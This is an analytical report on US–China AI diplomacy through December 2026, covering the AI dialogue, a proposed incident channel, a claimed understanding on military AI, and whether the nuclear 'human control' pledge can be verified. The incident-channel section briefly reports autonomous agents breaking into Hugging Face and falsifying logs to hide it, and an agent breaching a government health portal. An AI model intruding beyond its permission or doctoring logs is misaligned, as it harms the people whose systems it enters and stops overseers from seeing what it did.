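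If small steps build trust, later agreements should be deeper and have some link to the earlier ones. For example, negotiators might start from the Lima wording, or a channel between officials might survive a dispute over Taiwan or chips. This view is hard to disprove because its supporters can always reply that trust needs more time. But they should become less confident if years of contact produce no working exchange of incident warnings or testing practices.

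Fear could produce deeper cooperation even if the Lima statement had no effect. In both Fudenberg and Koh's model and that of Roussel and colleagues, a large enough rise in danger can move two rivals from racing to restraint. An agreement on limits soon after a frightening accident would therefore be good evidence that limits were attainable, but weak evidence that the Lima statement had helped bring them about. The evidence that it had helped would be stronger if cooperation had already begun to deepen before the accident.

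## What the two governments have done since 2024

China called the Geneva talks of May 2024 a "first meeting", but there seems never to have been a second. Neither government appears to have announced one in Biden's last months or in 2025, and officials' wording in 2026 suggests that the series had ended. In May 2026 Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to "launch" an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. Four months later China's commerce ministry announced a "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so Geneva apparently belonged to a different series.

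Neither government seems to have formally closed the Geneva channel. Sullivan, who had handled the subject with Wang Yi, left office with Biden in January 2025, and the new administration was soon rejecting AI texts at the UN and elsewhere. AI dropped out of the relationship, though the two sides still talked a good deal about other matters. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, and by September 2026 their trade teams had reached an eighth round of consultations. When AI came up again in May 2026, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an Agence France-Presse report published by TAG24, noted that little further cooperation had followed the Lima statement.

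### Beijing, May 2026

By then both governments had a new reason to talk. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it, and analysts told AFP that both presidents were worried about autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons. On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

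Rivals can want this without trusting each other much, since neither gains when a criminal gang can shut down hospitals. It would still require more of them than the Lima sentence did, because keeping a model away from such groups means its developer must guard it against theft, screen its customers and not publish it. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so a serious protocol would probably disrupt their business more than that of leading American companies, which mostly keep theirs private. The White House had also recently accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology.

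Guo confirmed the dialogue on 19 May but did not mention a protocol in the remarks news agencies reported. A protocol had been an announced plan in May, but by September Bessent was describing protocols as something future discussions could address. They might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Neither government has published a protocol.

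Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, expected a broader agenda than in 2024, perhaps including AI's effect on youth employment. He also told AFP that keeping disputes over advanced chips in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", but the governments did nearly the opposite.

### Eight hours in New York

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. They discussed trade and AI for about eight hours, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of incidents such as security threats, and the two sides had agreed to meet again.

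China's commerce ministry gave a fuller account on 28 September, in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. It said the consultations ran from 20 to 23 September, first in New York and then in Washington. He Lifeng and Bessent had agreed to establish an AI dialogue within the trade consultations they already led, and had held its first session, where they exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI.

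The dialogue promised in Beijing did take place, but neither account includes how much of the time was spent on AI. In Geneva, about nine officials on each side had spent seven hours on AI alone. In New York, the two sides discussed AI on the same day as a tariff truce, farm purchases and the supply of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The New York meeting, also called a "first" meeting, may well have been shorter than the one in Geneva.

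The new arrangement does have advantages. A vice premier and a Treasury secretary can settle matters that the mid-level officials in Geneva could only report back on. They also meet often for other reasons, so the AI talks don't require a special trip. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation turned quickly to export controls. China now discusses AI and its economic complaints in the same talks, which probably makes the dialogue more attractive to Beijing.

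The same arrangement means that the AI talks may stop if the trade talks break down, and that either side can demand tariff cuts in exchange for agreeing to a warning line. Trade officials also have no authority over weapons. The defence ministries were not on the published lists for Geneva, and moving the subject to the Treasury and China's economic officials did not bring it closer to those ministries.

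### Two texts from Washington

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote on 25 September in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, that the two presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its list of results the same day, and the Chinese State Council published its own on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes the AI passages from both. The commentary was right that there was no formal agreement, because the two governments issued separate texts and did not sign a common one.

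| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

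The passages match almost word for word, apart from the name and one preposition. As in Lima, officials must have settled the wording together, and each government then put in its preferred term. Because the passages match so closely, these two promises are better documented than anything else the two countries have agreed on AI since Biden left office.

The White House reported that Trump and Xi had both agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Yet Bessent had told reporters five days before the White House text appeared that "it's going to be called the US-China AI dialogue", and the Chinese text uses that name. On 28 September Guo spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*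 (2026). Xi may have gone along with Trump's term in conversation without meaning to adopt it. Either way, Beijing did not use the term even in its text announcing the dialogue, which is relevant to judging another agreement that an American official reported two months later.

In practice the two names mean the same thing, because Trump's officials use theirs for AI in general. The wording of the date could have caused more confusion, since "by November" might mean before the month began, while "in November" allows until the 30th. China's commerce ministry promised a session before the end of November. Neither passage includes an agenda, a list of participants or any task beyond exchanging views, and neither mentions weapons or limits on development. Guo added that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

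### How an incident channel would work

Two events from the summer of 2026 are examples of what the channel is meant to address. VOA reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

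If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Chinese security officers would have found American software inside a government network and might well have taken it for an attack ordered by Washington. A message sent promptly to say that a company had lost control of an agent and was shutting it down could have prevented a lot of trouble. It would have arrived only if several people had done their jobs in sequence.

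The company first has to find out, which is harder when the agents falsify the logs. Then it has to tell its own government, even though an admission could bring lawsuits, investigations and a worse reputation. A government that wants reliable reports therefore needs a law or regulation that requires them and penalizes companies that don't report. This is why Paul Triolo, the consultant quoted earlier, puts domestic reporting systems first.

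Officials then have to judge whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Every government network suffers attempted break-ins, so if the threshold is too low, the line will carry too many warnings for anyone to read carefully. If it is too high, the warning may come after the other side has drawn its own conclusions. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thinks anything affecting nuclear command and control, or similarly critical infrastructure, should quickly reach both leaders. That implies at least two thresholds, one for telling the other country's technical staff and a higher one for alerting the leaders.

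Both governments also need staff on duty at all hours to answer messages, because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington. The staff need enough technical knowledge to understand a message about an AI agent and enough authority to get systems disconnected. Triolo suggests they could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

The hardest problem is deciding what a warning should say. A useful one would say which systems the agent entered, how it got in and how to stop it. That information would also show the rival what the model can do and which weaknesses it can exploit, perhaps including some in the sender's own networks. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect such information. A bare message ("this was an accident") would reveal little, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same words. Technical details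 would make the claim more believable, but they are what each side most wants to withhold. The two governments' interests align more closely on deliberate attacks by criminals, because both want the criminals stopped and neither has to admit to anything.

The presidents have agreed to have a channel for AI incidents, and He and Bessent lead the talks that would set it up. The White House text gives no starting date and doesn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. Neither government appears to have named an office to run it or told its AI companies what they must report for this purpose. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as one the two countries were establishing.

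The first warnings might also come from the United States, the side that least expects to send them. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC in November that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. That is wrong, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models. If officials believe it, they may design a line for receiving warnings and give too little thought to how American companies would report incidents.

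### The weeks before Shenzhen

He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer spoke by video on the evening of 6 November, Beijing time. The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *何立峰与美财长、贸易代表视频通话* (2026) ("He Lifeng holds video call with US Treasury secretary and trade representative"), covers trade and China's "solemn concern" about recent American restrictions. It does not mention AI, although the next session of the dialogue was due within the month. They may still have discussed AI, since earlier Chinese readouts have omitted a lot.

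Four days later, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He said the aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange testing practices, as described earlier, and practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned them to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

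This was the most ambitious account any American official had given of the dialogue. Bessent described an exchange of methods, at the fourth of the five levels, rather than the exchange of views promised in the September texts. He said he expected this, but did not claim that Beijing had agreed to it.

Three days before the presidents met, the US Department of Commerce further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Xi went ahead with the meeting anyway. The timing suggests that neither the dialogue nor the planned summit had softened American policy on chips.

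### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of Trump's trip, and in the course of one interview he worded it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
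- nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

Taken literally, these are different rules. The first covers every military decision by a machine, the second covers only major operations, and the third covers only the launch. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asked whether a commander could approve the whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. The first wording would require a person to be involved in each strike. Under the third, a commander could approve an offensive in the morning and leave machines to pick the targets for the rest of the day. Udinmwen adds that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major.

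All three wordings cover much more than the Lima statement because they also apply to conventional weapons. Bessent's version would forbid launching a conventional strike on a missile base without any human involvement, which the Lima statement permits. The broadest wording might even cover the program that filters warning data, if choosing which signals officers see is a military decision.

Bessent's rule would cover a nuclear strike, which is a major military operation, but it requires less than the two presidents had already affirmed in Lima. They affirmed human "control" of the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas a person can be "involved" by pressing a key when told to. Bessent did not suggest that his rule replaced the Lima statement. In the same interview he discussed nuclear weapons separately, reporting a "very robust discussion" about containing their growth, according to Anews'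 *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

The evidence for the understanding is also much weaker than the evidence for Lima or the September texts. The Chinese readout has only Xi's general call for human control of AI. The Epoch Times, where Frudd's article first appeared, asked the White House for comment and had no reply before publication. No written text seems to exist. Bessent runs the Treasury, and neither country's defence ministry appears to have confirmed the understanding or issued an order to carry it out.

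Most likely, the presidents did talk about keeping humans in charge of AI, and Bessent reported Xi's general remark, or an exchange around it, as a more specific agreement. He would have had little reason to invent the whole thing. Xi may instead have said exactly what Bessent reported, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish it. Until China confirms a wording, the understanding should count as one government's description of a conversation.

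American military policy does not settle the matter either. In September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command could easily comply with the third of Bessent's wordings, because people would still launch the operations, but it might struggle to comply with the first. In June Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement in the US military's use of AI, but Congress had passed neither when Frudd wrote. A law would bind American commanders, unlike a remark to CNBC, but it would not be a promise to Beijing.

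### Guardrails, but no global rules

In Shenzhen Trump also rejected global regulation of AI and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump then told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good. At the White House the day after the meeting, he announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they were. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

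These remarks conflict less than they seem to. Trump's diplomats had opposed UN oversight of military AI but welcomed talks outside the UN, and a modest arrangement with one other country fits that position. His condition about money probably rules out any limit that would slow American companies, but it allows a warning line and perhaps shared advice on testing.

The declaration on nuclear war that Trump, Xi and Putin issued the same day mentions neither AI nor human control. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists the declaration's subjects as UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented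 summit*.

A declaration on nuclear risk by the three largest nuclear powers would have been the obvious place to repeat the Lima sentence. Since the United States and China had already affirmed it, repeating it there would have been an easy way to extend the principle to Russia. If Sullivan was right that Russia had opposed similar language, Moscow may have kept the sentence out, but it is just as possible that nobody proposed it.

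The dialogue on nuclear risks that the three leaders promised could still matter more than the omission. China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in July 2024, and has always refused three-way negotiations on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller. Talks about risk would not require China to reduce its arsenal. If they begin, they would be the first sign of Beijing accepting something on nuclear weapons that it had previously turned down. Wang Yi said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, but that does not commit any of them to a meeting.

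### The November exchange

In November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had formally confirmed the next session of the 2026 dialogue for the 27th. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue takes the stage") says that officials had been working out the agenda and participants in person and online. It cites no official or document for the date.

By 3 December neither government appears to have announced that the session had taken place or been postponed. This silence is informative because both countries had publicised much more routine meetings in November. Their new Board of Trade held its first talks on agriculture in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced them the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Officers from the two navies and air forces discussed safety at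 sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, and the Chinese navy issued a statement on the last day, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The commerce ministry had also announced September's AI session within days.

The second session was most likely postponed. The two sides may have met quietly, or they may regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue. But the commerce ministry had described a dialogue led by He and Bessent, and neither government seems to have called Shenzhen its second session. A delay of a few weeks would mean little in itself. However, the Geneva series also ended without an announcement, so there is more reason to suspect that this dialogue has lapsed than there would normally be after a first postponement.

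Relations had worsened by the end of the month. Washington announced plans for 20 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, Beijing imposed export controls on some advanced robots, and three US departments and agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. The truce in the trade war was due to expire in January, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI by restricting rented computing power. It also objected to US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue.

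Other contacts continued, including crisis communication talks between defence officials in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two militaries were also still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which Beijing had revealed after the September summit, but differing views within the US administration had slowed the work. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami in mid-December, where they are likely to focus mainly on the tariff truce. They could also use the meeting to announce a new date for the AI session.

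The table gives the position on 3 December 2026, with the farm talks included for comparison.

| Promise | Made | Due | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the Geneva talks | Implied by China, May 2024 | No date | No second round announced |
| Launch an intergovernmental AI dialogue | Beijing, May 2026 | No date | Met; first session held in September |
| Protocol against misuse by non-state actors | Bessent, May 2026 | No date | No text published |
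| Next exchange in the AI dialogue | Washington, September 2026 | November 2026 | No announcement that it took place |
| Incident channel | Washington, September 2026 | No date | Agreed; no sign that it is working |
| Memorandum on preventing military accidents | Revealed by Beijing after the September summit | No date | Unfinished |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected by Bessent, November 2026 | No date | Nothing announced |
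| Human involvement in major military actions | Shenzhen, by Bessent's account | Not stated | No text; China has not confirmed it |
| Action plan for a stable relationship | Shenzhen, by China's account | No date | Not published |
| Three-power dialogue on nuclear risks | Shenzhen, November 2026 | No date | No meeting announced |
| *For comparison:* talks on agriculture | Washington, September 2026 | No date | Met, 23–24 November |

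## Whether anyone can check that the nuclear pledge is kept

Outsiders can usually tell whether a scheduled meeting took place, but it is much harder for them to check whether the Lima statement is being followed, because it concerns the inner workings of each country's most secret systems. A launch decision has five stages, and AI could be used in any of them.

### From the first sensor to the missile crew

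The American procedure, the better known of the two, begins with satellites and ground radars that watch for missiles. Software has done part of this work for decades, including at the Soviet centre where Petrov was on duty in 1983. Newer AI might tell a missile from a forest fire more reliably, but it might also miss a kind of launch that was not in its training data.

Officers then judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. American officers look for agreement between satellites and radars before they trust a warning, because the two work on different physical principles and are unlikely to fail in the same way. An AI program could merge data from both into a single estimate within seconds, but officers who saw only that estimate could not check whether the satellites and radars agreed.

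In the third stage, staff present options to the leader. Planners write most of these long before any crisis. AI could update the target lists, estimate casualties or predict how the enemy would respond to each option.

The fourth stage is authorisation. In the US, only the president can order a nuclear attack, and he proves his identity to commanders with a secret code. In China, the order comes from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. AI has no obvious use here unless a government wants a machine to decide whether to launch if its leaders are dead or out of reach.

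Finally, commanders transmit the order as a short coded message, and crews check that it is genuine before they launch. AI could route the message around destroyed links, help authenticate it, or replace the crews.

The Lima statement covers the fourth stage and little else. A system that launched weapons because it misread a garbled message would also violate the statement, because no person would have decided to launch. But once a leader has given a genuine order, the statement does not require that people, rather than machines, carry it out.

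### American rules since 2024

About three weeks before Lima, the Biden administration turned its 2022 commitment into an instruction to officials. Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, which *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) summarised as a prohibition on using AI to get around existing launch protocols. A companion framework listed uses of AI that agencies had to avoid, including removing a human from the actions the 2022 commitment covered, from informing the president to executing an order, potentially all five stages.

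In December, Congress passed *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law on defence policy. The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise three nuclear safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is one that a person has to take for a weapon to be used, so failing to stop a machine would not count. Congress assumed that the president makes the decision, and the safeguards mostly protect what happens afterwards.

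Congress was more encouraging about the earlier stages, where it saw opportunities for AI to make early warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. The advocacy group Encode helped to draft the section, and its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* presents the section as allowing AI in early warning while leaving final authorisation to humans. The drafters probably intended this, but they wrote "should not" rather than "shall not" and attached no test, report or penalty. Encode also calls the section the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, although the executive branch had already adopted its own.

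Trump rescinded the October memorandum and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). On any ordinary reading, that guidance includes the framework and its nuclear prohibition. The published text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An unsupervised warning filter might meet that requirement if somebody could switch it off, even if nobody checked what it discarded. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may contain the old prohibition, a looser one, or nothing on the subject.

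Washington does not appear to have given up human control. Section 1638 still stands, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum, and Trump's diplomats had joined Britain and France in restating the 2022 commitment at the UN seven months earlier. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. That position is consistent with the Lima statement, but it allows extensive use of AI in the first three stages, and the clearest published instruction to officials about those stages is now gone.

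Some senators want a firmer rule on the launch decision. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA that would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. The draft would bind American forces, which the Lima statement does not do, but it would cover hardly any more of the process leading to a launch.

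It is not law either. The House passed its own version of the act by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed the week before, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Congress still had to negotiate a common text as of 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain.

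The table compares how far each text reaches.

| Stage | Lima statement | 2022 US commitment | Section 1638 | Senate draft for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | No | If critical to informing the decision | No; encourages AI to secure warning networks | No |
| Assessment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Options | No | Yes | No; encourages AI in planning | No |
| Authorisation | Yes | Yes | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |
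| Transmission | Not after a genuine order | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Congress can check some of this itself. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes two requirements in the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act. The Pentagon must send the defence committees an unclassified notice within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must also develop a standard way of assessing its AI models and apply it to every "major" system by January 2028.

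Neither requirement fits nuclear warning well. A program that filters satellite data is not a weapon, so the directive probably does not apply to it. A major system must have at least 500 users a year, so a program used only by a few shifts of warning officers might not qualify. Basumallik and colleagues make the general point that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. They also quote a January 2026 memo in which Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He was writing about military AI in general, but officials who share that view are unlikely to volunteer for extra checks.

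### What China discloses

The Chinese government's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, November 2025) calls the command of the country's nuclear forces "highly centralized under a streamlined and efficient process" that makes units follow the Central Military Commission's orders exactly. It credits strict regulations and "reliable technical means" with preventing unauthorised or accidental launches.

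These claims concern authorisation and transmission, and outsiders can learn little about AI from them. People might carry out every step of a streamlined process, or much of it might be automatic. The passage on nuclear policy does not describe what software does at any stage.

The State Council Information Office writes that China is improving its strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response. US intelligence agencies go further and believe China is building a force that could fire much sooner. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military call this posture "early warning counterstrike", in which China would detect incoming missiles and launch its own before the incoming ones landed. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* notes that Beijing's wording addresses the agencies' claim without confirming it.

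A Chinese shift to launching on warning would make the Lima statement less useful even if China fully complied with it. If a country waits until warheads have exploded on its territory, a false warning does limited harm, because nothing explodes. If it launches on warning, its leader must rely on the sensors and the assessment, and the Lima statement covers neither. The United States has had this problem for decades because it has kept the option of launching on warning.

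China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first depends on the same information. The white paper repeats the promise and commits China to "striking only after being attacked", but the passage does not define when an attack begins. If an attack begins when the enemy launches, a false launch warning caused by a software error could lead a Chinese leader to start a nuclear war while believing he was keeping the promise.

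Outsiders know little about the Chinese system partly because Beijing wants it that way. In its white paper, Beijing argues that each state should decide for itself how transparent to be, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present. This is reasonable for the weaker side, since a small arsenal survives partly by being hard to find. But it leaves outsiders without the kind of material they have on the United States, where senators publish draft rules and argue over the gaps. Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* points out that the white paper does not acknowledge the expansion of Chinese nuclear forces that analysts spotted from open sources in 2021. Beijing is unlikely to discuss its software if it will not discuss missile silos, which are large and easy to see in the desert.

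American intelligence agencies have published little to fill the gap. According to a commentary from CEPA, a US think tank that works on European security, the Defense Intelligence Agency's October 2024 report on rival nuclear forces did not mention AI in its pages on China's deterrent. The agency did find "reduced transparency" around the Chinese programme. Readers of the public report cannot tell whether the agency saw no sign of AI, saw something it was unsure of, or preferred not to reveal what it knew.

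### Why inspectors could do so little

Before the Lima meeting, an article in Lawfare argued that the US and China might take a long time to agree on nuclear command, partly because verification would be hard. The two states reached an agreement within the year by leaving verification out of it.

China accepts inspection and monitoring under some arms control agreements. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to China's State Council Information Office. It also hosts stations that detect nuclear tests. But inspectors can sample the tanks and residues at a chemical plant, and stations can detect the tremors from a nuclear explosion and any radioactive particles it releases. Warning software leaves no comparable physical evidence. The building, computers and screens look the same whether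 a program stores data or decides what officers see. Technicians could also change the program's role overnight with an update.

Inspectors who got inside would still have to establish that the program they saw was the one in use and that no second system existed elsewhere. If the program was a modern AI model, they could not predict from its code how it would behave in untested situations. They would also need to know how people used it. Officers who have thirty seconds to overrule a machine, and expect punishment if they are wrong, may have very little control over it, even if official procedures give them the final decision.

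The greater obstacle is that an inspection would reveal weaknesses in a country's nuclear command system. An enemy who understood the warning system would know which launches it might miss and what false data it might accept. An enemy who knew how launches are authorised would know whom to kill first, and one who knew how orders are transmitted would know which links to cut and perhaps how to forge an order. A thorough inspection could therefore make nuclear war more likely, because the inspecting side might be tempted to strike first or the inspected side might fear that it would.

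New START's inspectors avoided much of this problem because they could count warheads without learning how the warheads worked. Inspectors checking software would have to learn how it works. China would probably resist this more strongly than the United States, because its nuclear force is smaller and an enemy that could delay its response might hope to destroy most of that force.

Cryptography offers limited help. A government could give its rival a digital fingerprint of a program, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the program. After a false alarm, it could reveal the program and show that the fingerprint matched. This would prove that the program existed when the fingerprint was made and that nobody had since rewritten it to hide a fault, but not that it was running during the false alarm.

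### Weaker substitutes for inspection

The two governments have made a nuclear promise that could not be verified before. In June 1998 they declared that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other. Target coordinates are data that crews can reload within minutes, so neither side could confirm that the other had complied. China still cited the declaration in its white paper 27 years later. Such a promise can evidently last a long time without verification, but that does not show whether either government kept it.

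Exchanging doctrine would be the easiest next step. China says that since 1995 it has published two white papers on arms control and ten on national defence, and submitted six reports under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry 2025) describes Beijing as embracing transparency selectively and on its own terms, but an exchange of written policies could probably meet those terms.

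Such an exchange would help most when a policy changes. Less than three weeks after Trump signed his memorandum, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that it had replaced Biden's. Chinese planners could therefore know that the old guidance was gone, but not what the classified annex would replace it with. An American official could have told them whether the nuclear prohibition survived. They could not have verified the answer, but they would have had less reason to assume the worst.

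Each government could also describe its authorisation procedures, including how many people have to act before a launch, whether any program can start the process, and what happens if the leaders are dead. The last answer would be the most valuable, because states are most tempted to automate for that situation. Governments would also be least willing to give it, since a truthful answer might show an enemy that killing a few people would prevent retaliation.

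Declaring excluded functions looks more promising. Each government would list things that its software does not do. For example:

- no program can produce a valid launch order;
- no program reports an attack to the leader until officers have compared at least two kinds of sensor;
- no program discards warning data without keeping a copy that people can review.

The second and third items would cover the adviser and the filter, both of which the Lima wording permits. None of the items reveals how a system works. A government could still lie about all three, but the lie would be harder to explain away. If a defector produced documents showing that a program had bypassed the officers, nobody could argue that the officers had been "involved" in some looser sense.

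Officials may treat anything missing from a list as allowed. A list would also require China to accept much more than the narrow principle it has accepted so far. A smaller project would be to define "human control" in the glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers maintain. China led the work on both editions and is proud of it.

All of these measures would make it clearer what the two states had promised. None would let either state detect a violation.

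### What an absence of reports would show

Years without a reported breach of the Lima statement would be good evidence of compliance only if a breach would probably have become public.

The Soviet experience suggests that public reports might not reveal a breach of the pledge. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a nuclear launch system, in the 1980s, but the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s, from people with knowledge of the system. Accounts differ on how much of it was automatic and whether people kept the final say.

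The absence of leaks is only weak evidence that the pledge is being kept. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a government has secretly automated its launch decision, and that such a secret has a 5 per cent chance of leaking within two years. After two years without a leak, the observer should lower the estimate from 10 per cent to about 9.5. If inspectors with an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a system found nothing, the estimate should instead fall to about 2 per cent.

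The lack of a reported breach is therefore not useful evidence of compliance. The governments' own safety is still a fairly good reason to think that both keep a person in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But that reason was just as good before the Lima statement, and it applies much less to the software that person relies on to know whether an attack is under way.

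## Experiments on whether people keep control when AI advises them

Under the Lima statement, a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but that person may depend on software for nearly everything they know about an attack. Two kinds of experiment help show how much control such a person would have. In the first, people do a task with advice from a machine, and researchers count how often they defer to it. In the second, AI models play the leaders in an invented crisis, which gives some idea of what the models might advise.

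People can misuse a machine's advice in two ways. Automation bias means relying on the machine more than its record justifies, and algorithm aversion means rejecting its good advice. Both have probably led to deaths. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification, and crews' habit of leaving the automatic settings on, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Petrov was right to distrust his computers in 1983, but an officer who always distrusted them would also dismiss a true warning.

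### Friend or enemy?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, a survey of about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to look. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer.

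The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Participants read that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The advice was randomly right or wrong. These three factors made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

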